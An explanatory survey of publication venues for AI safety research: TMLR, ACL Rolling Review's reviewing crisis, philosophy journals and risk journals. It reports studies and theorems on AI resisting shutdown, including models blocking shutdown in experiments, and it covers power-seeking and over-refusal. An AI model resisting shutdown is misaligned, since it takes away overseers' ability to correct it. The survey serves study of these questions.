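TMLR leaves significance out of its acceptance criteria mainly because people are bad at judging it early. It wants to publish work on topics that mainstream venues may not yet accept but that could become important. Safety is a plausible example, since the big conferences accepted hardly any safety papers in 2019, though few people may have been writing them. A reviewer that year could easily have dismissed a study of whether chatbots resist shutdown as science fiction, which would not have been grounds for rejection under TMLR's rules.

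The policy helps some kinds of alignment research more than others. TMLR covers intelligence that arises through learning, so a proof about ideal agents that never learn may be out of scope. An action editor can also reject a paper because TMLR has nobody qualified to review it, which is most likely to happen to the theoretical work that already has trouble finding referees.

Certifications require the judgement of importance that the acceptance test leaves out. The same few reviewers make that judgement, and they can be just as wrong about it as a conference committee. If they underrate a sound paper, it misses out on a label and perhaps a poster but is still published and citable, whereas a conference would reject it and the authors would have to start again. That seems a good arrangement for authors and for anyone who needs to know whether a particular result is reliable.

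TMLR's system works less well for readers who want to know which results matter for safety, because its certifications reward contributions to machine learning in general. None of them depends on whether a finding would help prevent harm from AI. The Alignment journal has chosen a stricter test of a paper's value.

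## How does ACL Rolling Review handle language model safety papers?

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) is a shared pool of reviewers for the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. Unlike TMLR, it does not publish papers. Large language models grew out of NLP, so these conferences are an obvious place to send research on the models' safety.

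### From the pool to a conference

In each ARR cycle, three reviewers assess a paper and its authors can reply before an area chair writes the meta-review. If the authors then commit the paper to a conference instead of revising it, the conference's senior area chairs make recommendations and its program chairs decide whether to accept it. ARR's own senior area chairs supervise the reviewing but do not recommend acceptance or rejection, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*.

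The ACL, the association behind ARR, holds an annual conference also called ACL. For ACL 2026, authors in the main cycle submitted by 5 January, received reviews on 10 March and had four days to commit their papers to the conference. Decisions were scheduled for 4 April, 89 days after the submission deadline, which is close to ICML's 92 days.

ACL (2026) counts 12,148 submissions from two ARR cycles, but authors committed only 6,564 papers to the conference. The conference accepted 2,296 for the main program and 2,163 for Findings, a companion publication for papers that the main program does not take. Together, these make up 37% of submissions but 68% of committed papers. Desk rejections and withdrawals explain some of the gap between submissions and commitments, but many authors presumably read their reviews and decided to revise or go elsewhere.

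Unlike TMLR, ARR has submission deadlines, and they have become less frequent. Cycles lasted six weeks in early 2022 and eight weeks from October 2022. ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025) records a switch to ten weeks in May 2025, so an author who misses a deadline by a day may have to wait more than two months for the next one.

A revised paper goes back to its original reviewers and area chair where possible. The authors must answer every criticism, either by describing the change they made or by explaining why they disagree. They can ask for new reviewers if they give a reason. ACL Rolling Review shows new reviewers the old reviews only after they have submitted their own, so that they form an independent view. This process is closer to a journal's revision round than anything ICML offers. Unlike at TMLR, however, the reviews stay private, so readers of a published safety paper cannot see what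 the reviewers doubted.

The ACL also has two journals, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL) and *Computational Linguistics*. Neither is part of ARR, and authors may not have a paper under review at ARR and a journal at the same time. Authors can present accepted journal articles at the ACL's conferences. According to *AAAI Conferences*, from *Computational Linguistics*, that journal's authors can also present their articles at AAAI, a general AI conference.

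### Limitations, checklists and ethics

ARR has required every paper to include a limitations section since December 2023, and it desk-rejects papers without one. The section doesn't count towards the limit of eight pages for a long paper or four for a short one, so authors can be frank without losing space. They may not use it to add results. In its guidelines, ARR warns reviewers not to treat an admitted limitation as a weakness in itself.

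This rule is useful in safety research, but it cannot make authors notice a limitation, and they can still make a sweeping claim in the abstract and qualify it eight pages later. TMLR addresses sweeping claims more directly by making authors narrow them.

Authors also complete a "responsible NLP" checklist, in which they must disclose any use of AI for writing or coding. Reviewers see the answers, and ARR can reject a paper without review if the answers are misleading. Since 2025, the ACL conference has published the checklists of accepted papers.

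If a reviewer or area chair flags an ethical problem, a separate committee examines the paper. ACL 2026 had 171 ethics reviewers. Older figures suggest that ethics reviewers seldom block a paper. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* lists 156 flagged papers for a 2021 conference that did not use ARR. The committee reviewed 113 of them, accepted 15 conditionally and rejected four.

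Theoretical work fits ARR less well. ARR does not require reviewers to read appendices, and it tells authors to put any derivation that matters for correctness in the main text. A 30-page manuscript that is half proofs would have the same trouble at ARR as at ICML. ARR welcomes researchers from other fields, but only if they contribute to the computational processing of language, which excludes most work on ideal agents.

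### Where safety papers go

Authors choose a subject area when they submit, and ARR uses it to find reviewers. The call for ACL 2026 listed the area "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" (large language models), and NAACL's call for a 2027 conference, *main conference papers*, also lists it. ARR's general call has no such area.

The most likely explanation is that the general call has an older list of areas. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog* shows that the editors revised the areas with conference chairs in January and August 2026. The call for the target conference is therefore the better guide for anyone submitting a safety paper.

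Before the change, safety work was spread across several areas. ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* for April 2024 listed red teaming under language modeling, and policy and governance under ethics. Interpretability included "explanation faithfulness", meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model did. Reviewers in those areas would probably know the methods but might not know why alignment researchers cared about a paper's question. A dedicated area should help if enough safety researchers sign up to review.

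The front matter of the ACL 2026 proceedings gives separate submission and acceptance counts only for that year's special theme, explaining how language models work, and not for the safety area. The conference received 124 papers on the theme, which overlaps with interpretability, and accepted 29 for the main program and 27 for Findings. The combined acceptance rate was 45%, compared with 37% for all papers.

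Three papers from ACL 2026 give an idea of the safety work that goes through ARR. All of them concern unintended effects of training:

- *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, a short paper by Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, studies unlearning, which is training meant to remove a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour from a model. They connect it with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones.
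- In *Privacy Collapse*, which UKP Lab's *ACL 2026 accepts 10 UKP papers* (2026) lists among its main-program papers, Goel, Emde and colleagues find that harmless-looking fine-tuning (further training on new data) can damage a model's contextual privacy. This is its sense of which information is appropriate to share in which setting. A patient's diagnosis, for example, belongs in a letter to a doctor but not in one to an employer.
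- *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, in a publication list at UCLA, addresses the opposite fault, in which safety training makes a model turn down harmless requests. A model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". The method works on the model's internal activity while it is answering, so it does not depend on retraining the model.

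The first two papers warn that damage can occur. One well-controlled experiment can establish this, so the claim fits in four or eight pages. Finding out how often the damage occurs in the models that companies release would take much more work, and a company would need to know this before deciding how much testing to do after each round of training.

### More papers than reviewers

ARR's reviewers have far more work than they did three years ago. The figures below come from two ACL Rolling Review posts, *ARR October Cycle Update* (2023) and *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from those figures, assuming three reviews per paper.

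| Cycle | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Reviews each must write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,271 | 1,437 | 0.88 | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1.22 | 3.7 |
| May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1.61 | 4.8 |

Between January and May 2026, submissions rose by 62% and reviewers by 23%. The number of area chairs barely changed, so each oversaw twelve papers instead of about seven. Some of the increase was seasonal, because authors favour the cycles that feed the biggest conferences. But May submissions were also about double those in the same cycle a year earlier, in line with the growth at ICLR and STOC.

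For two years ARR had tried to solve the problem by requiring authors to do more reviewing. From April 2024, one author of each paper had to volunteer as a reviewer. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, some big laboratories then named the same senior person for all their papers. In February 2025, ARR required the named author to write at least four reviews, and from May it required every qualified author to review. By January 2026 it was desk-rejecting papers if any author failed to register as a reviewer or area chair.

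In May, these rules did not provide enough reviewers for the number of submissions. The editors lowered the qualifications for reviewers and assigned extra reviews to people with several submissions, including some who had asked for a light load. In June, they apologized for the late notice and for abrupt replies to stressed authors, and admitted that the extra work might make reviews worse. They called the overload a "luxury problem" caused by too many papers written in good faith.

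By September, ACL Rolling Review was also worried about bad-faith submissions. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record, and that some papers were spam. That 38% is about 6,500 papers, and without them each reviewer would have had three reviews to write instead of nearly five. However, some of the authors with no record may be newcomers who wrote good papers.

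Under these conditions, reviewers for ACL 2026 missed many invented references, which are easier to detect than flawed experiments. Reviewers had already caught many papers that cited works that do not exist, but when the organizers checked the final versions of accepted papers, they found more than 100 others with the same fault and rejected them.

### A qualified reviewer or a lottery

In October 2026, ARR began to limit how many papers it reviews. It guarantees a review only for submissions that have a "qualified service contributor", someone with a suitable publication record who will serve as a reviewer or chair in that cycle. The contributor, who is usually but not necessarily an author, must know the paper and vouch that it is ready for consideration at a top conference. ARR can penalize people who keep endorsing poor work.

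A contributor can support at most two submissions by agreeing to write up to ten reviews. Submissions without a contributor enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and ARR desk-rejects those not selected. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers in a cycle, or more than five as first author. Few people write 20 papers in a ten-week cycle, so these limits mainly stop extreme cases.

The odds in the lottery depend on how hard the contributors work. Suppose that 38 of every 100 submissions have no contributor, as a rough match for the May figure, and that all the contributors serve as reviewers:

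| Reviews per supported paper | Total reviews from 62 supported papers | Reviews left after those 62 papers get three each | Lottery papers reviewed, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 186 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 248 | 62 | 20 |
| 5 | 310 | 124 | 38 |

ARR could review every paper at the maximum load of five reviews per supported paper, but its reviewers would be working as hard as they did in May. Volunteers would add reviews, while contributors who drop out or serve as area chairs would reduce the total.

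It is too early to say how well this works. The October deadline was 12 October, and judging by its blog index, ARR had published no figures on submissions or the lottery by 23 November. Authors should get meta-reviews on 18 December, and NAACL will announce its decisions in February 2027.

Newcomers from outside language research will probably find ARR harder to use. An alignment researcher at a large company or university can probably find a qualified colleague, but an independent researcher whose work has appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum may have to ask a near-stranger to read the paper, vouch for it and write up to five reviews of other people's work. ARR has broadened its qualifications, takes suggestions for more venues to recognize, and plans to match newcomers with mentors. Experienced ARR reviewers without the usual publications can also apply for approval, but this does not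 help newcomers.

Resubmission is also a problem, because a revised paper again needs a contributor or a win in the lottery. If the odds were one in two each time, only a quarter of papers without a contributor would be reviewed both times. An author whose revision lost the lottery could still commit the first reviews to a conference, but would lose the chance to have a revision reviewed, one of ARR's main advantages.

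The editors considered giving every newcomer one free submission but decided against it. Most authors with unsupported papers in May had submitted only one, so the exemption would have readmitted nearly all of those papers. Refusing it is a reasonable response to the shortage of reviewers, but a careful first paper may get no review because of other people's spam.

The policy also does not guarantee reviewers with the right expertise. A contributor can work in a different area from the paper, so the reviewer added for a safety paper might specialize in machine translation. If safety submissions grow faster than the number of qualified safety researchers, reviews of those papers could get worse even if ARR has enough reviewers overall.

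### Should conference review be lighter?

The cap is meant to preserve full review for the papers that get in. Some critics doubt that this is possible. Reiter wrote in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?* (July 2026) that ARR would collapse without major changes, and that nobody could review 17,000 papers well in three months. Reiter proposes using two reviewers instead of three, dropping or shortening author responses, and ending the distinction between the main program and Findings. Under this proposal, serious papers would move to journals as journal capacity grew. Reiter co-edits the journal TACL and discloses this interest.

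Reiter argues in part that reviewers are bad at spotting important work. One of the papers that won the ACL's 2026 awards for lasting influence was by a master's student and appeared at a student workshop. Reiter also argues that if a conference exists to publish unusual ideas, it should accept more papers and check them less. That would help newcomers with unusual ideas about safety, who need a sponsor or luck under the new policy.

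Lighter review would be worse for anyone relying on a safety result. A company that wants to know whether fine-tuning damages privacy needs someone to have checked the experiment, and under Reiter's plan journals would do that checking. They are far from ready to do so. ACL 2026 included 27 papers from TACL and four from *Computational Linguistics*, compared with 4,459 from ARR.

ARR is also trying to improve its reviews. Since March 2026, reviewers have been able to paste their criticisms into REVAS, an AI tool that comments on the review without seeing the paper. It can flag criticisms that dismiss a topic as too niche or demand an unnecessary experiment, both of which a paper on an unfamiliar safety question could receive. In the first trial, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews improved after editing, though the evidence is weak because REVAS itself measured the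 improvement. REVAS also cannot tell whether a criticism is correct, so papers still need reviewers who know the subject and have time to read them.

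## What have philosophy and ethics journals contributed?

Unlike machine learning researchers, philosophers who write about AI safety don't have to choose between a journal and a conference, because philosophers publish their main work in journals. Referees rarely have an experiment to rerun, so they concentrate on whether the conclusion follows, which assumptions the author has left unstated, and whether someone has already answered the argument.

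Slow review usually does little harm to these arguments, which can stay relevant for years. Philosophers were still disputing Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis in 2025 and 2026. Benjamin Levinstein's article on why researchers still had no lie detector for language models is an exception, because a working detector would make it out of date.

### The journals

Several established journals publish philosophical work on AI safety, though most also cover other topics. *Philosophical Studies* is a general philosophy journal, and *Minds and Machines* covered the philosophy of AI long before its 2012 special issue. In a much-discussed 2024 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that a chatbot's false statements are "bullshit" rather than hallucinations, because the system produces text without concern for truth.

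One debate ran across two journals. In *AI & Society*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, make a catastrophe less likely. People can give these agents goals in plain English. Inchul Yum objected that if such agents are easy to align, criminals can easily align them with criminal goals. Kirk-Giannini replied in *Philosophy & Technology* with a four-page article, dated 2024 in PhilArchive's *Results for 'AI safety'*. The newer journal *AI and Ethics* has published Leonard Dung's comparison of ways to reduce catastrophic risks, according to a publication list at FAU, a German university.

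Guido Löhr and Vincent Müller, who edited the 2012 issue of *Minds and Machines*, founded *Philosophy of AI* because they thought the subject needed its own journal. In an editorial for its first volume, Löhr wrote that the existing journals extended well beyond either AI or philosophy. *Philosophy of AI* uses double-blind review and charges neither readers nor authors. It publishes articles as they become ready. In *New articles published!*, Löhr and Müller (2026) announced four in July.

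In August, LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026) announced another journal that is free for authors and open to more mathematical work. It covers decision theory as well as the philosophy of AI, and its referees might be willing to check the kind of proof that ICML reviewers are allowed to skip.

### A fellowship and a special issue

The largest single collection of this work is a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* that grew out of a fellowship. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, paid philosophers, from PhD students to professors, to study AI safety and clarify its basic concepts. They heard from speakers in both fields, including the ethicist Shelly Kagan and the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna. The fellows wrote eighteen papers and set up the special issue, which Kirk-Giannini, one of the fellows, edited with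 CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks. Submissions were due by 1 November 2023.

The articles first appeared online one at a time. In 2025, volume 182, issue 7 brought together 22 articles on AI, which fill 584 pages in the contents list at the Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek. Judging by their titles, they divide roughly as follows:

| Subject | Articles | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
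| Values and rules for AI | 6 | Should an AI follow people's preferences or something else? |
| The size and nature of the risk | 4 | Could many small harms add up to a catastrophe? |
| Shutdown | 3 | Can designers build a capable AI that lets people switch it off? |
| Goals and rationality | 3 | Do most goals call for the same means? |
| The interests of AI systems | 2 | Do safety measures conflict with an AI's own welfare? |
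| Deception | 2 | Can researchers tell when a model is lying? |
| Concepts | 2 | What counts as AI safety? |

At least seven of the 22 lead authors had been fellows, and Kirk-Giannini co-wrote the opening article. As with the special issues of 2012, many contributors knew the editors. But the issue also included articles that departed from the views of the organization that paid for the fellowship. Thorstad argued against the singularity hypothesis, the fellow J. Dmitri Gallow questioned whether most goals lead to power-seeking, and another article argued that safety work could make a disaster worse.

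Publication was slow by computer science standards. CAIS lists a draft of William D'Alessandro's article in May 2023. The journal accepted it a year later and put it online 19 days after that.

### Would an AI let people switch it off?

One of the fellows, Elliott Thornley, studied an obvious answer to worries about dangerous AI, which is to turn it off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The first of three theorems shows why this is hard:

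1. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely.
2. It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.
3. Its preferences are consistent. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and it would rather have a higher chance of a better outcome.
4. So if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent a press. If it prefers the alternative, it will try to cause one.

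Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being switched off at 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average. Blocking it, so that the chance of a press falls to 10%, is worth 9.2. The agent will therefore block the button if doing so sacrifices less than 3.2 in value. Thornley also shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button, which is a drawback because long-term projects require patience.

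In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the theorem but doubts that it supports fears of an existential catastrophe. The model leaves out the moment when a person asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request might convince an AI that continuing would be disastrous, so it would then prefer to be off. Or the AI might care about respecting people's wishes. It would then not be indifferent to interfering with the button, and the second step would fail.

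Both replies depend on the AI caring at least somewhat about people, which many alignment researchers are unsure how to achieve. Thorstad answers that an AI can be far from perfectly aligned and still care enough not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right, but the disagreement then turns into one about what training makes AI systems care about, which neither the theorem nor the dog example can settle.

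Experiments give mixed evidence. In the TMLR study of shutdown resistance, the three most capable of thirteen models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time without an instruction to allow shutdown. By Thorstad's account, the instruction reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Interpretability researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. A clear request therefore makes a large difference, as Thorstad's argument predicts, though none of these tests gave a model the chance to do serious harm.

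Thornley's work has also led to a training method. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so that they would have no reason to resist being switched off. They measured this neutrality as

−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the longer run scores 0.

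Thorstad objects that this makes the agents worse at their job. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 101 in a long one. An ordinary agent learns to prolong the run and collects 101, while a neutral agent averages 51. Cullen and colleagues knew about this loss, and some of it is unavoidable, because they wanted agents that wouldn't do anything it takes to prolong a run. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often more advanced systems would otherwise resist shutdown.

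### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

The shutdown problem is a special case of Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources. The simplest argument for this claim relies on counting outcomes. In a hypothetical case, there are four possible outcomes, each equally likely to be an agent's favourite. Switching off leads to one of them and staying on keeps the other three available, so the odds are three to one that the agent wants to stay on.

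Krakovna and János Kramár built a more sophisticated version in 2023. As Thorstad explains, they assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have produced the best behaviour in training. For every set that favours shutdown in a new situation, they could make another that favours staying on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. With enough such states, the probability that the agent prefers shutdown becomes arbitrarily small.

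But training also affects what an agent does in new situations. Thorstad observes that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), another paper by Thorstad, adds that we can't predict much about an agent's behavior from what would happen under most rearrangements of its values.

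Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* tested Bostrom's claim with standard decision theory. According to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, it shows that some of the traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals. They suggest strengthening the arguments with assumptions about the AI's circumstances. For example, AI systems would have more reason to seek power if people constantly destroyed and replaced them and frustrated most of their goals.

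Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the claim. He argues that without knowing an agent's goals, one can't always say which option gives it more power. A fortune and an army are useful for different things, so which brings more power depends partly on what their owner wants. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

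Philosophers have also challenged Bostrom's idea that an agent will protect its goals from change. Pattison (2025), in *July Edition*, summarizes a *Philosophical Studies* article in which Southan, Ward and Semler raise a "timing problem". They argue that an agent that gives up a goal before acting on it is not irrational, because it has not failed to pursue any goal it still has. One possible reply is that the agent still has the old goal when it decides whether to accept the change, and can foresee that accepting would defeat that goal.

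These articles have made Bostrom's claim about power-seeking more precise without refuting it. Predicting that an AI will seek power now requires some evidence about its training, circumstances or opportunities, not just the number of possible goals.

### Could safety measures make a disaster worse?

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne compare AI safety to climbing. A climber who is certain to fall would do better to fall from a low height, and good equipment only lets the climber get higher first. Their argument, as PhilArchive summarizes it, has three assumptions:

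1. AI systems will inevitably fail.
2. The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it will do.
3. Safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.

If all three are true, safety measures do more harm than good on average. This conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. Suppose an unprotected system is certain to fail and do 1 unit of harm, while a protected one would do 10 units if it failed. If the protected system is also certain to fail, protection makes the harm ten times greater. If it has only a 5% chance of failing, the expected harm is 0.5, and protection halves the harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three replies, including the optimistic one that failure is avoidable, and find problems with each. Even so, a reader who thinks safety measures have a fair chance of preventing failure altogether need not accept the conclusion.

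In another article, *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Goldstein propose a method for estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity. They describe four ways to survive: AI research reaches a technical limit, people ban the research, researchers align powerful systems, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had a 50% chance of working when the others had failed, the risk would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each had only a 10% chance, the risk would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

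*Philosophy of AI* published the article with four commentaries, and the authors replied in December 2025. In one commentary, Dung points out that the list may be incomplete. For example, aligned systems might restrain the others in a world with many superintelligent systems. A fifth way to survive with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6% risk, so the method gives an upper limit rather than an estimate. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) accept both points but doubt that they have missed enough to change the result much.

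They also compare Dung's scenario with one that has a single superintelligence. If 40% of such systems would be aligned, humanity would have a 40% chance of surviving with a single system. If many systems bargained, humanity might be sure of surviving with about 40% of the world's resources, which most people would prefer. But the systems might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might be stronger.

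Rory Svarc's commentary argues that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, just as rival countries often coexist. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other partly because their power is comparable, whereas people may be unable to deter a superintelligence. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that anger over lost jobs could lead to a ban on AI. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such anger has usually delayed machines rather than stopped them, with exceptions such as New Jersey's continuing ban on drivers pumping their own petrol.

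The format of this volume required Cappelen and his co-authors to answer four critics in print, whereas authors can ignore critics on a forum. It also let readers see the authors change their position, which confidential review would have hidden.

### What should alignment aim at?

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, published *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* in *Minds and Machines* in 2020. Gabriel distinguishes between aligning an AI with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can conflict. For example, a user might tell an AI to order cigarettes even though smoking is against their interests. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel argues that designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, instead of trying to identify the one true moral theory.

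In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI might be dangerous even if it followed deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and on rules such as not harming people. For example, some philosophers hold that it is wrong to have children, because nobody can consent to being born and every life contains suffering. An AI that applied a rule against harm this way might try to prevent future generations from being born.

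D'Alessandro argues that we could never be confident enough that an AI follows the correct morality to assume that any harm it does is justified. We would have to be sure that we had chosen the right rules, that training had instilled them, that the AI applied them correctly, and that its shortcuts were accurate. If we were 95% sure of each, and the four were independent, we would be only 81% sure of all four. D'Alessandro concludes that safety should come first when the potential harm is extreme, partly because people can undo a safety measure but not an extinction.

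Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. Researchers often talk as if only catastrophes counted, and this affects who gets funding and whom governments consult. The broad definition is hard to fault as a description of the field's goal, but an editor still has to find suitable referees, and an expert on biased hiring software may know nothing about theorems about AI shutdown.

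### Philosophers and the forums

Some people on LessWrong complain that academic philosophers rediscover ideas from the forums or ignore them. *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, later published in *Philosophical Studies*, proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. When Simon Goldstein posted a draft, a commenter objected that the idea was not new. Goldstein answered that a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues had considered the idea only briefly before dismissing it, and asked for other examples. The commenter said they had not kept track of any "because it's not useful". The exchange is preserved on the page *All of Simon Goldstein's Comments + Replies*.

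The charge of rediscovery is weak here, since the draft cited the earlier paper and developed an idea its authors had dropped. Other fellows also posted their work on LessWrong to get comments, in a series called *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. But they had been paid to learn about AI safety, so they were probably more familiar with the forums than most philosophers.

The opposite complaint, that forum writers ignore philosophy, also has some truth. Forum writers often claimed that mathematical results show any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be led into choices that leave it worse off. Thornley's 2023 draft *There Are No Coherence Theorems* challenged that claim, but philosophers and economists had been questioning the assumptions behind expected utility for decades. Still, LessWrong's readers have never rejected philosophy altogether. Even an old post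 there, *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, noted that readers had massively upvoted a list of useful contributions by mainstream philosophers.

Another LessWrong user, Wei Dai, thought philosophers underestimated how hard their own subject was. Dai asked whether any of them had called for a pause in AI development to allow more time for the philosophical problems. Goldstein replied that many of the philosophers he knew in AI safety would love a pause, but he wasn't sure any had explicitly called for one. He said they held back partly because they expected such a call to fail and did not want to waste their influence. Dai answered that their silence might be helping to make a pause unattainable. A journal article would be unlikely to reveal this private support for a pause, because articles seldom mention what their authors privately hope for.

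Discussion on the forum also raised the practical question, for *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, of what it would mean for an AI to shut "itself" off if it runs as a swarm of separate calls to a model. A philosophy referee could easily have missed this question. Goldstein suggested that, for an agent with a running memory, shutting off could mean adding nothing more to that memory. He also expected an AI with human-level intelligence to have some idea of what counted as itself, but agreed that the language models of the time probably did not.

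## What have risk, futures and policy journals published on AI catastrophe?

Risk analysts ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, what would have to happen first and where someone could intervene, while philosophers ask whether an argument that AI will cause one holds up. Risk analysts took up the subject early because they already had methods for estimating the odds of very rare disasters. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimate the odds of a reactor meltdown from the chances of smaller failures, because there have been too few meltdowns to calculate the odds from records alone. An analyst can treat AI in the same way without the working system or benchmark score that reviewers at a machine learning conference would usually want to see.

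The journals had also published on extreme subjects before, such as "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in *Risk Analysis* in 2007. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found that the number of documents mentioning global catastrophic or existential risk rose from about 10 a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was one of the two largest topics. *Futures* and *AI & Society* published many of these documents, but by different groups of authors, and no journal covered the whole field. Jehn and colleagues suggested that the field might need a new journal.

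For now, authors choose a journal by the type of argument. A forecast might suit *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, a proposal for new rules might suit the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, and an article for one country's officials can go to a national journal. For example, *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, in New Zealand's *Policy Quarterly*, recommends that the country set up a dedicated group to turn research on such risks into policy.

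### Bostrom in *Global Policy*

Bostrom's 2012 article was about the goals of machines. In three later articles for *Global Policy*, he discussed what people should do about dangerous technology in general.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argues that even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value, because such a risk threatens humanity's entire future. For example, if 10 trillion people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 million lives on average. He proposes the "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

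In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk by how much value humanity would lose, because this ties the field to one group's idea of what is valuable. They describe that idea as utilitarian, transhumanist and focused on the very long term, and say most people do not share it. The objection matters little for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, but more for a future in which people live comfortably on Earth for a million years and never develop further. Bostrom's definition could count that future as a catastrophe because humanity would fall far short of its potential, though many people would be content with it.

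In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) asks which parts of AI research developers should make public. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is probably good, but openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could narrow the gap between developers racing to build advanced AI. Suppose the leading developer is a year ahead and needs six months for safety work. If publishing its code cuts the lead to two months, it can't finish that work without losing its lead.

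Keeping research secret is also risky. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. Secrecy could give the leading developer time to be careful, but outsiders would find it harder to see whether the developer was using that time well.

The third article, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has not drawn a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A black ball might be a biological technique that lets anyone with basic training kill millions. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, devastation will eventually become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Preventing it would require much stronger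 policing and global governance.

Ćirković's reply in the same journal, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that invention is not a random draw. It suggests mapping which technologies depend on which others, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid inventing them. This is an attractive alternative to mass surveillance, though a public map could also help anyone looking for a black ball. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson, who had also replied to Chalmers in 2012, questioned whether small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because he had not seen data showing such a trend.

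### A fault tree for superintelligence

None of these arguments gives the probability of a catastrophe. A fault tree is one way to calculate it. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and works down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, their probabilities combine like this:

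AND: *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

OR: *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, gains the power to dominate the world and causes a catastrophe. Six conditions near the top of the tree must all hold for the catastrophe to occur. They did not assign probabilities, because they thought rigorous estimates would need much more research. The numbers below are illustrative.

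| Condition | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | 0.8 |
| Someone builds an AI that can start the process | 0.5 |
| Containment fails | 0.5 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 |
| Nobody can deter it | 0.9 |

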